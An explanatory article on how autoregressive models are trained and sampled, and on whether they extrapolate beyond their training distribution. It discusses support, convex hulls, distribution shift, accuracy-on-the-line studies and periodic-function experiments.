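# Whether autoregressive sequence models can extend learned relations beyond their training data

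## How an autoregressive model is trained and used

An autoregressive model is a statistical model that gives a probability for each element of a sequence, conditional on the elements before it, which are called the history or context. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude do this with text, and other autoregressive models do it with sound, images and series of measurements. Such a model always predicts one step past what it has observed, but this does not establish whether it can apply a relation (the rule that links a history to what follows it) under conditions for which its training data contained no examples of that relation.

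In classical statistics, "autoregressive" refers to a narrower family of models, in which each value is a weighted sum of a few earlier values plus noise. Modern models replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

### The chain rule

The chain rule of probability turns the probability of a whole sequence into a product of next-element predictions:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

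The joint probability of a sequence is the product, over every position t, of p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where the bar means "given". *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) derives this by splitting off the last element with the identity p(a, b) = p(a | b) p(b), then repeating the step on the remaining elements until only p(x₁) is left. The result is exact for any distribution, and approximation enters only when a neural network supplies the factors.

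Take a melody of four notes, C, D, E, C, and some made-up probabilities:

| History | Next note | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | C | 0.5 |
| C | D | 0.4 |
| C, D | E | 0.5 |
| C, D, E | C | 0.2 |

The whole melody has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. Suppose the fourth note could also be F, with probability 0.6, or G, with probability 0.2. Then C, D, E, F has probability 0.06 and C, D, E, G has probability 0.02. The probabilities of the three melodies sum to 0.10, the probability of the opening C, D, E. If the probabilities at each step sum to one, the probabilities of all the complete melodies do too.

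The scheme works on any data that can be arranged as an ordered list. Sound is already ordered in time. Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, treated a recording as a series of at least 16,000 amplitude readings a second and rounded each reading to one of 256 levels, so the network produced 256 probabilities at each step. For images, researchers have to choose an order. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, ordered the pixels row by row and the values within each pixel as red, green, then blue. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels becomes a list of 12,288 numbers.

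Sequences that long take a lot of computation, so many later systems compress the data first and then predict tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A text token is a word or a piece of one. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the usual way of building the vocabulary with the string "abcababc". Merging the most common neighbouring pair, "ab", into a new symbol d gives "dcddc", and merging "dc" into e gives "ede". This shortens the string from eight symbols to three but enlarges the vocabulary. An image token stands for a patch of a picture. *Emu3.5* (2025), from the Chinese institute BAAI, describes a model with a single vocabulary of 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 image tokens. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 1,024 image tokens, and the model predicts words and pictures with the same objective.

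Mathematically, an autoregressive model can predict the elements of a sequence in any order. In practice the order matters, because some of the resulting predictions are harder for a finite network than others, as *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) points out. Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Generative Modelling* that text and audio usually have a clear order, while images do not.

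### Training on true histories

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the sequences in the training data are as probable as the network can make them. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Developers usually minimise the negative logarithm of the probability, since the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for each element:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

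For the melody above, with natural logarithms, the terms are 0.69, 0.92, 0.69 and 1.61, which add up to a loss of 3.91. The last note adds the most because the model gave it the lowest probability. If training raises the probability of that note, C, from 0.2 to 0.4, the loss on this melody falls by 0.69, but the combined probability of F and G must fall by 0.2. Suppose that ten recordings open with C, D, E, and that the next note is F in six of them, C in two and G in two. The total loss over the ten fourth notes is lowest when the model gives F, C and G probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Maximum likelihood training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data.

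Every history in that sum comes from the data. When the network predicts the fourth note, it receives the real first three, even if it would have guessed others. This is usually called teacher forcing, a term Chen's *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) also uses. It makes training fast because all the histories are known in advance. Many networks can therefore compute the predictions for every position at once, with a mask that keeps each prediction from drawing on later elements.

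Baptista and colleagues rewrite the expected loss as a constant that training cannot change plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-element distribution and the model's. This divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The average weights each history by how often the data produce it, so the model's predictions after a history that the data never produce do not affect the expected loss.

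An autoregressive model still makes a definite prediction when given a history it did not see in training. It uses the same parameters for every history, so fitting the training histories also determines its output for the others. The network represents each token as a point in space, which Baptista and colleagues say lets it interpolate to sequences absent from the training data. However, many different functions fit the same finite data, and which one training finds depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some functions over others.

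### Context window, sampling and rollout

A network can use only a limited stretch of history, called its context window. With a window of k elements, the prediction p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) becomes p(xₜ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ₋₁), and anything earlier has no direct effect on it. The WaveNet that generated free-form speech had a window of about 300 milliseconds, or some 4,800 readings at 16,000 a second, which is enough for two or three speech sounds. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, had a window of 4,096 tokens. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. The model's own output also takes up room in the window.

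A trained model gives a probability for each possible next element, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable element, so after C, D, E it always chooses F. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it chooses F about six times in ten. A setting called temperature, τ, adjusts sampling by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.5, the chance of F rises from 0.6 to about 0.82, and the chances of C and G drop to about 0.09 each. Lowering τ from 1 toward zero brings sampling closer to greedy decoding.

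To produce more than one element, the program appends its choice to the history and runs the model again. Generating many steps this way is called a rollout. During a rollout, the model's own outputs become its later inputs. This never happened in training, which used true histories, so an early mistake can lead to further ones. A user can start a rollout from nothing or from a given opening, called the prompt, which stays fixed while the model continues it.

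### Training distribution, support and held-out tests

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training sequences come. For a language model, it is something like all the text its developers might have collected, of which they used a large sample. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability.

An input can be new and still lie within the support of the training distribution. Three octaves of a piano have 36 keys, which allow 36⁸ different eight-note melodies, about 2.8 trillion. Sixty hours of continuous playing at ten notes a second would contain about two million runs of eight notes, less than one in a million of the possibilities. Almost any melody that someone invents on those keys will therefore be missing from the recordings, even though the same process could have produced it. A melody that uses a thirty-seventh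 key lies outside the support if no player in the training distribution ever touches that key.

Developers usually test a model by setting aside part of the data before training and measuring the loss on it afterwards. The WaveNet team used such a set to tune the model and to check for overfitting, which means fitting the particular training examples at the expense of new ones. A good score on the held-out data shows that the model has not merely memorised its examples. But because those data come from the training distribution, the score does not directly measure how the model performs on inputs outside that distribution's support.

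To measure whether a model can extend a relation beyond its training data, an experimenter has to withhold a whole regime, a range of conditions under which the relation holds, such as a span of pitches, a length or a combination of features. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, made puzzles from 40 abstract rules, wrote each puzzle as a sequence of 81 tokens, and left five of the rules out of training. At test time, the autoregressive models received the first 72 tokens of a puzzle they had not seen and generated the last nine. The test included an ordinary held-out test on new puzzles from the 35 trained rules, as well as puzzles from the five rules that were new to the models.

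### Reinforcement learning, search and checking

Many models in use are trained further after they learn to predict the next element. The model in *Emu3.5* first learned to predict the next token from about 13 trillion tokens, a stage known as pretraining. Its developers then trained it on examples of the tasks they wanted it to perform, and after that with reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole sequences, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Baptista and colleagues describe a common version that maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the divergence between the new model and the old one, which keeps the model from changing too much. Unlike pretraining, this stage requires running the model on its own output. It also changes what the probabilities mean. After pretraining, a probability of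 0.6 for F estimates how often F follows in the data, but if the reward favours melodies that end on C, the model will play C more often than the data would justify.

A regime that is absent from the original training data may have come up repeatedly in the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, where good attempts were rewarded. The model would then be succeeding at a task it had practised, so calling the regime unseen requires knowing what the model encountered in both stages of training.

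Search and checking add to what a model can achieve without changing its parameters. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence. If the first choice is between A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, but the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, the sequence through B is more probable, at 0.36 against 0.30. Beam search would find it by keeping several partial sequences at each step. A program that can recognise a correct solution helps more. If a model solves a problem in only 2% of independent attempts, a hundred attempts will include at least one success about 87% of the time, and the program can pick it out. The combined system looks reliable on a problem where the model's single best guess is usually wrong, and that reliability is partly due to the checker.

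### The piano

A hypothetical model of raw sound has trained only on recordings of one piano played in its three middle octaves, from the C below middle C (about 131 hertz) to the B almost two octaves above middle C (about 988 hertz). Such a model is plausible, since WaveNet trained on some 60 hours of solo piano, though without this limit on pitch. The hypothetical model can also take a list of keys to play as an extra input, much as WaveNet could take the identity of a speaker.

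To check whether the model can handle a new melody in the octaves it was trained on, the user supplies the keys for a tune that is in none of the recordings and listens to the result. This is generalising to new inputs, because each key is familiar and only the arrangement is new. Recordings set aside before training would test this well.

Forecasting is the prediction of later points in a sequence from its observed history. For example, a user plays ten seconds of a tune and has the model generate the rest without a list of keys. A window of 300 milliseconds would hold barely a note or two, so the model needs a much longer one to capture the tune. There may be many good continuations, so a model can forecast well without matching the one the pianist had in mind.

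The user asks for the C at 2,093 hertz, more than an octave above the highest training note. This is extending a relation, because the model must predict correctly in a regime that its training data did not cover. The training data does contain this frequency, since the C at 523 hertz has an overtone at four times its own frequency, but never as a note in its own right. The Cs in the training data are at 131, 262 and 523 hertz, and a model that had learned that frequency doubles with each octave could work out the higher ones. It would also have to get the tone right, since high piano notes die away sooner than low ones. Another model might have stored 36 separate sounds, one for each key, and produce noise or the nearest stored sound when asked for a thirty-seventh. The two models could score the same on every recording from the middle octaves, including held-out ones.

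When a rising scale reaches the B at 988 hertz, the obvious next note is a C that is not in the model's training data. Even if the model correctly predicts that C comes next, it may not be able to produce the sound.

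## What counts as a new input

A new tune in the middle octaves and the C at 2,093 hertz are both absent from the hypothetical piano model's training data, but they relate differently to the training distribution.

### Fresh draws from the training distribution

The mildest kind of new input is another draw from the distribution that produced the training data. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. case, for "independent and identically distributed". Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, write the expected loss of a model f on a distribution D as

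ℓ_D(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from D

For an autoregressive model, x is the history and y is the next element. ℓ is the loss on a single prediction, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything D can produce. A model generalises to new inputs if its expected loss on the training distribution is low.

The lowest possible expected loss depends on the data. After the opening C, D, E, the next note was F, C or G with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Even a perfect model has an expected loss of 0.95 because the earlier notes do not determine the next one. A model that assigns each of the three notes a probability of one third has an expected loss of 1.10, so it could improve by at most 0.15.

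Held-out data give an estimate of the expected loss. With 10,000 independent examples, a measured error rate of 5% is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Neighbouring notes in one recording are not independent, so a fair test sets aside whole recordings.

### Different inputs inside the support

Suppose that every opening in a collection of melodies has exactly one correct next note. Rising openings make up 99% of the collection and falling ones 1%. A model trained on it gets the next note wrong after 5% of the rising openings and 40% of the falling ones, so its expected error is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 5.35%. Falling openings are inside the support, but the model handles them badly, and the expected error barely reflects this because they are so rare. Getting every one of them right would lower it by only 0.4 percentage points.

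A second collection has equal numbers of rising and falling openings, and each opening has the same correct next note as before. The same model has an error of 22.5% on this collection. The change is a covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs changes but p(next | history) does not. An evaluator could have predicted the 22.5% from the original held-out set by weighting each example by its new probability divided by its old one. Each falling opening then counts 50 times and each rising one about half a time. A rollout also causes a covariate shift, since its histories come from the model instead of the data.

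Researchers often create a distribution shift for language models by changing the wording of a task while keeping the right answers. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that adding typos to questions about prices lowered accuracy from 96% to 80%. Rephrasing the template of another task lowered it from 98% to 71%, while lengthening the prompts in a third lowered it by one percentage point. These prompts are "out-of-distribution" in the sense that they differ from the original prompts. Similar text may still appear in the model's pretraining data, since ordinary web text is full of typos.

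### Inputs outside the support

If the training collection contains no falling openings, the weight for a falling opening is 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined, and the held-out set has no such examples to weight. More data from the same distribution would not help. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) explains that a distribution does not determine conditional probabilities on a set of inputs to which it gives zero probability. The claim that p(next | history) is unchanged is therefore meaningless for such inputs, unless something other than the training distribution determines the right answer. For a piano that could be the physics of strings, and for sums the rules of arithmetic.

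The three Cs in the piano recordings show the problem in numbers. Count octaves from the lowest C, so that k is 0, 1 and 2, and compare two formulas for the frequency in hertz:

130.8 × 2ᵏ and 130.8 × (1 + k/2 + k²/2)

A formula that doubles at each step and a quadratic can both give the frequencies of three Cs, 130.8, 261.6 and 523.2 Hz, at k = 0, 1 and 2. At k = 4, the doubling formula gives 2,093 Hz and the quadratic gives about 1,439 Hz. Any recording of those three Cs fits both formulas equally well, so the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Researchers call this underspecification.

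*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a way to measure a change in the relation between inputs and answers even when the supports differ. It pairs training inputs with test inputs by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another over the least total distance, and then compares the answers within each pair. The resulting quantity is well defined, but it does not measure whether one rule covers both sets. If the rule is y = 2x, the training inputs are 1 and 2, and the test inputs are 3 and 4, then the training answers are 2 and 4 and the test answers are 6 and 8. The answers differ under any pairing, although the rule is the same.

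### A changed relation

The relation can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new group of pianists opens with C, D, E as often as before, but now continues with G 60% of the time, F 20% and C 20%. A model that kept its old probabilities would have an expected loss of 1.39, up from 0.95, although every history is familiar. Many researchers call this change in the conditional probabilities "concept shift". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news articles into local and world news, where the right label depends on where the newspaper is. If 100 of 1,000 articles are about Leeds and 100 about Lyon, a classifier that perfectly learned the labels of a Leeds paper gets 200 wrong for a Lyon paper, and the change can't be detected from the articles alone.

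Whether this counts as a changed relation depends on what the input includes. If each article came with the name of its newspaper's city, one relation would cover both papers, and Lyon would be a new input. An autoregressive model can often receive such information in its history, so naming the source in the prompt can turn a changed conditional into a covariate shift, or into an input outside the support if the model never saw that source in training.

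### Interpolation and the convex hull

Many people describe new inputs in terms of interpolation and extrapolation, which can be defined exactly using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. On a line, it is the stretch from the lowest point to the highest, and in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction at a point in the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction anywhere else.

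Suppose a recording contains three notes, each described by loudness and pitch on scales from 0 to 1: a soft low note (0, 0), a loud low note (1, 0) and a soft high note (0, 1). The note (0.2, 0.3) lies inside their convex hull, since it is 0.5 × (0, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1). The note (0.6, 0.6) lies outside, although its loudness and pitch are each within the range of the recording.

A point can be inside the support but outside the hull, or the reverse. If a distribution produces points on a circle, every new point is in the support but outside the hull of the earlier points. The centre of the circle usually ends up inside the hull, even though the distribution never produces it.

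Balestriero and colleagues argue that new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data when the data has more than about 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made this observation about i.i.d. data, explaining that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. Half the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies in the outer 0.7% of its radius, and the flat faces of a hull exclude most of that outer layer.

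Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved how many points it takes to fill the ball. For n points spread uniformly through a ball of d dimensions, with

n = (d / 2x)^(d/2)

the probability that one more point lands in their hull tends to e⁻ˣ as d grows. For even odds, x is ln 2, or about 0.693. At d = 100 this gives (100 / 1.386)⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁹³ points. The formula is exact only in the limit, so the figure is rough, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

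Balestriero and colleagues give a much lower threshold, 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 1.1 × 10¹³ at d = 100, close to the number of tokens Emu3.5 was trained on. However, the 1988 theorem they cite concerns a different event, in which every point lies outside the hull of the others. The correct threshold is higher, which strengthens their case.

An input can therefore lie outside the hull without being hard. Image classifiers do well on held-out photographs, nearly all of which lie outside the hull of the training photographs. But this is not evidence that the classifiers can extend a relation, because the held-out photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs. The term "extrapolation" cannot distinguish a new tune in the middle octaves from a note on a thirty-seventh key if it covers both.

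### Drawing the hull in a learned representation

Most test images can fall outside the hull of the training images even when it is drawn around the numbers that a network's layers compute from each image, which may be more relevant than the raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with the 512 numbers that the network ResNet-18 computes for each image. When they used 30 of those numbers, picked at random, only 1% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lay inside the hull.

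Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected to using neurons' responses as the coordinates for judging whether an input is new. For example, two neurons may respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at its own preferred value. As the quantity moves from one training value to another, the pair of responses traces a curve that leaves the straight line joining the two training points. The inputs along the way are therefore inside the convex hull of the training data when described by the quantity, but outside it when described by the responses.

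To find the underlying quantities, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder on the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. The classifiers kept their accuracy with only eight numbers in the narrow layer, and sometimes with four. In those compressed spaces, almost all test images lay inside the hull.

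Whether a test image falls inside the convex hull of the training images depends on the choice of coordinates, but when the space has few dimensions, finding most test images inside the hull is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. When Balestriero and colleagues used only 10 of the 512 numbers a network computed for each image, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull. With an untrained network, the figure was 91%. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that hull membership was a poor guide to errors. In a 16-dimensional version of the compressed space, where about half the test images fell inside the hull, distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes much better.

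An experiment in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows when a representation does help. Networks were trained to predict 1/r², where r is a point's distance from the centre. Some of them computed r exactly and had to learn only how the answer depends on it. Their error was about the same at angles absent from training (0.046) as at familiar ones (0.049), because the answer doesn't depend on angle and a point at a new angle still has a familiar r. Computing r did not help at distances absent from training, where r itself was new and the error was 4.88, twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks.

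A bad representation can also bring new inputs inside the hull. If the piano model represented the thirty-seventh key the same way as the thirty-sixth, the new input would coincide with a training point, and the model would play the wrong note.

### Accuracy on the line

Geometry does not reliably predict how a model will do on shifted data, and classical theory only limits how far apart a model's accuracies on two distributions can be, with a bound that grows with the distance between the distributions. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found a much more regular relationship between the two accuracies. In each experiment, they trained a varied set of models on one distribution, then plotted each model's accuracy on data from a shifted distribution against its accuracy on held-out data from the original. They trained more than 3,000 models in all, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests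 to modern neural networks.

The points fell close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled both axes with the probit function. This function treats an accuracy as the share of a normal distribution that lies below some point, and gives that point's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On a line through zero with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84% accuracy on the original data would have about 76% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% would have about 92%.

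In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
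| Wildlife photos from some camera traps | Photos from other camera traps | 66 pretrained | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife photos | Photos from other camera traps | 63 trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Training the CIFAR-10 models for longer, using more data from the same distribution or changing the settings moved them along the same line relating original accuracy to shifted accuracy. Their shifted accuracy was lower than their original accuracy, but could be predicted from it.

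Miller and colleagues offered a simple mathematical explanation, which assumes that the shift moves the data in a random direction chosen independently of the models. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction any given model uses to separate the classes, so the shift barely affects the ranking of the models. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The explanation fails if the shift changes the features the models rely on.

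### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to the linear relation between accuracy on original and shifted data. In Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, the shifted data come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals had between about 50% (chance) and 95% accuracy on images from the new one. The linear fit was also weak when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.44, but noise with the same covariance as the images gave an R² of 0.93.

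Models' accuracy on the original data can even be negatively correlated with their accuracy on shifted data. For example, a set of photographs might show equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. In the shifted set, only 5% of each are on their usual ground. A model that classifies by the animal's shape with 80% accuracy scores 80% on both sets, while one that classifies only by the ground scores 95% on the first and 5% on the second. Any given photograph has the same correct label in both sets, so this is a covariate shift. But the probability that an animal on grass is a cow falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so the relation the second model relies on has changed.

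Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this kind of trade-off in Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. For Camelyon17, they took ten pretrained networks and retrained each one's last layer many times, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Within most networks, versions that did better on the original hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes. They conclude that earlier studies missed the trade-off by sampling too narrow a range of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled training examples combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution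 accuracy negative.

A positive correlation over a test set can also hide a negative one in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches a shifted test set for examples on which better models do worse (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). On photos from a new camera trap, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, which included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots. On chest X-rays, it was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images.

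A program built to find negative correlations may find them by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models that weren't used to choose it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the hardest images showed only a weak one. The search found little on one benchmark with a shift from photographs and paintings to sketches, where the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained 6% of the images. In the preprint, they describe the overall correlation as "often" an artifact of averaging, but in the published version they write that it "can be" one. The softer wording fits the results, which vary widely between datasets.

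Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears because many benchmark test sets leave the misleading correlations in place. If the cows in the shifted photographs are still mostly on grass, a model that relies on grass loses no accuracy. On this view, the line depends partly on which shifts researchers chose to test.

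### A new source with the same relation

Most of these tests change the source of the inputs but keep the relation between input and output the same. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that much of the research on distribution shift assumes that p(y | x), the probability of an output given an input, is fixed. A cat in CIFAR-10.2 is still labelled a cat, and a tumour is still labelled a tumour when another hospital's stain changes how it looks. The set of possible outputs also stays the same, so no model has to produce an output that was absent from its training data.

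This matters for methods that estimate accuracy without labels, such as checking how often different models agree. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, the rank correlation between agreement and performance was 0.926 on one shifted image set and 0.979 on another. But in the 1/r² experiment, the ordinary networks agreed closely at unseen distances and were all wrong, because their predictions all continued in straight lines in the same direction.

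Pretraining makes it harder to say which inputs are new. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10 and its re-created test sets without further training, so that neither had an advantage. The accuracy gap between the original and re-created test sets was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10, but it did not vanish. Part of the original gap therefore came from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the re-created images being harder for the models.

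Most of these tests would be like giving the piano model a recording of a different piano, or of the same piano in another room, with every note still in the three middle octaves.

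## Predicting the next point from its history

Every forecast is for a time later than any in the data, but the input a model needs may still resemble its training inputs. A sine wave sampled at steps of π/6 repeats every 12 steps, with the readings 0, 0.5, 0.866, 1, 0.866, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.866, −1, −0.866 and −0.5. Suppose a model trains on four cycles, from t = 0 to t = 47, and must then predict the reading at t = 1,001.

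One approach is regression on time, where the model learns a function from t to the reading. Its input, 1,001, is then about twenty times larger than any in training. Autoregressive models use regression on history instead, so their inputs are earlier readings. For a sine wave, two of them are enough:

x(t+1) = 2cos(ω) × x(t) − x(t−1)

Here ω is the angle the wave advances at each step. The formula follows from the identity sin(a + ω) + sin(a − ω) = 2cos(ω) sin(a). With ω = π/6 the coefficient 2cos(ω) is √3, or about 1.732, and the readings 0 and 0.5 generate the rest:

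- 1.732 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.866
- 1.732 × 0.866 − 0.5 = 1
- 1.732 × 1 − 0.866 = 0.866
- 1.732 × 0.866 − 1 = 0.5
- 1.732 × 0.5 − 0.866 = 0
- 1.732 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

Time does not appear in the rule. The model can predict the reading at t = 1,001 from the two before it, 1 and 0.866. The same pair came before t = 5, and the next reading is 0.5 both times. The wave produces only 12 different pairs of neighbouring readings, so the first 14 readings contain every pair the model will be given, along with the reading that follows it.

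A table of those 12 pairs would predict every later point of the wave perfectly without containing any rule, so a perfect forecast of this wave is no evidence that a model could apply the recurrence anywhere else. But if the model has to be a weighted sum of two readings, four readings are enough to determine the weights. If the weights are a and b, 0.866 = 0.5a + 0b gives a = 1.732, and 1 = 0.866a + 0.5b then gives b = −1.

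### Networks that take time as their input

In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained networks on functions such as sin(x) for x between −5 and 5, then tested them outside that range. The networks fitted the training points but did not continue the wave. The output of networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, continued in a straight line, while that of networks with tanh units, whose output levels off, approached a constant. The paper proves that both kinds of network must eventually behave this way outside the training range.

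As a remedy, they proposed a new unit called Snake, which computes x + sin²(ax)/a and so has a periodic term built in. In their test, a Snake network continued sin(x) at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong amplitude. They also proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the whole line, though the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the weights to do so.

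Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that when a wave's frequency is unknown, training usually does not find a solution that works beyond the training data. Snake networks often drifted to high frequencies that fitted the training points but failed beyond them. The paper also directly compares regression on time with regression on earlier outputs, using a GRU, a type of recurrent network. When its input was time, the GRU recovered a wave from noisy data inside the training range but could not continue it outside. When its input was its own earlier outputs, it continued the wave fairly well, with some loss of accuracy as it went further.

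Their benchmark used periodic signals scaled between −1 and 1, with five periods on each side of zero for training and the next five for testing. Snake networks had a mean squared error of 0.375, compared with 0.071 for GRUs with a window of seven readings. The best method, at 0.046, used time as its input, but first estimated the period and replaced each time with its remainder after division by that period, so with a period of 12, t = 1,001 becomes 5.

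*From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes new times using values the model has already seen. Its forecaster, TabPFN-TS, treats each time step as a row in a table, described partly by the sines and cosines of its position in the day, the week and other cycles. One experiment shows why it needs both. Given only sin(t), the model could reproduce sin(nt) for odd n but not for even n. In the 12-step wave, for example, the sine is 0.5 at both steps 1 and 5, so a model given only the sine receives the same input at both. Odd multiples of the frequency have equal values at those two steps, but even multiples have opposite values, which the model can't predict from identical inputs. Adding the cosine distinguishes the two steps, and the model then reproduced the even multiples too.

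Regression on time can therefore work if someone chooses coordinates that map future times onto past ones. Without such coordinates, newer architectures still have the same problem. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on sin(x) from −3π to 3π, with x written out in digits. The model failed outside that interval.

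### Doubling the amplitude

A history-based model gets no such help once the wave itself changes. For example, a learned function could store the 12 histories of the original wave and return whatever value followed the closest one. This function agrees with the exact recurrence only on the training data.

If the amplitude doubles, the readings become 0, 1, 1.732, 2 and so on, and none of the new pairs was in the training data. The recurrence still works, because doubling both of its inputs doubles its output: 1.732 × 1 − 0 = 1.732. The stored function uses the closest match to the history (0, 1), which is (0, 0.5), and predicts 0.866. The history is now (1, 0.866), which is in the training data, so the next predictions are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These follow the original wave, which has half the correct amplitude. Because the forecast is still a sine wave, the error isn't visible from the forecast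 alone.

Dividing each series by its own standard deviation before forecasting would make the doubled wave identical to the original. The stored function would then predict it correctly, but only because the programmer had supplied the fact that amplitude does not matter.

### Changing the frequency

The coefficient 1.732 belongs to a single frequency. On a wave with a period of 10 steps, whose readings begin 0, 0.588, 0.951, the original recurrence predicts 1.059 where the true value is 0.951. A model that handles several frequencies has to work out the coefficient from the history, and three readings are enough for that:

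c = [x(t) + x(t−2)] / x(t−1), and then x(t+1) = c × x(t) − x(t−1)

This rule is no longer linear, and it needs another past value when x(t−1) is zero, but it holds at every frequency. For the period-10 wave, c = (0.951 + 0) / 0.588 = 1.618, so the prediction is 1.618 × 0.951 − 0.588 = 0.951.

Suppose a second stored function uses histories of three readings, taken from training waves of amplitude one with every whole-number period from 8 to 16 except 10. The period-10 history is new but close to stored ones. The nearest, from the period-11 wave, is (0, 0.541, 0.910), so the function predicts that wave's next reading, 0.990, with an error of 0.04. The error is much larger for a wave with a period of 5. Its readings are 0, 0.951, 0.588, −0.588 and −0.951, all within the familiar range from −1 to 1, but no training wave rises and falls that fast. The nearest stored history to its first three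 readings is (0, 0.707, 1), so the function predicts 0.707. The exact rule gives c = 0.618 and the correct answer, −0.588.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with repeating strings of digits. They trained transformers on strings with periods of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, then showed them more than two cycles of each test string before having them continue it. A transformer that encoded the distance between digits stayed highly accurate at the missing period of 7 and declined somewhat at 2, 3, 11 and 12. One that encoded each digit's absolute position did much worse on these untrained periods, although both were almost perfect on the trained ones. Absolute position is a form of time, so the result resembles the GRU comparison.

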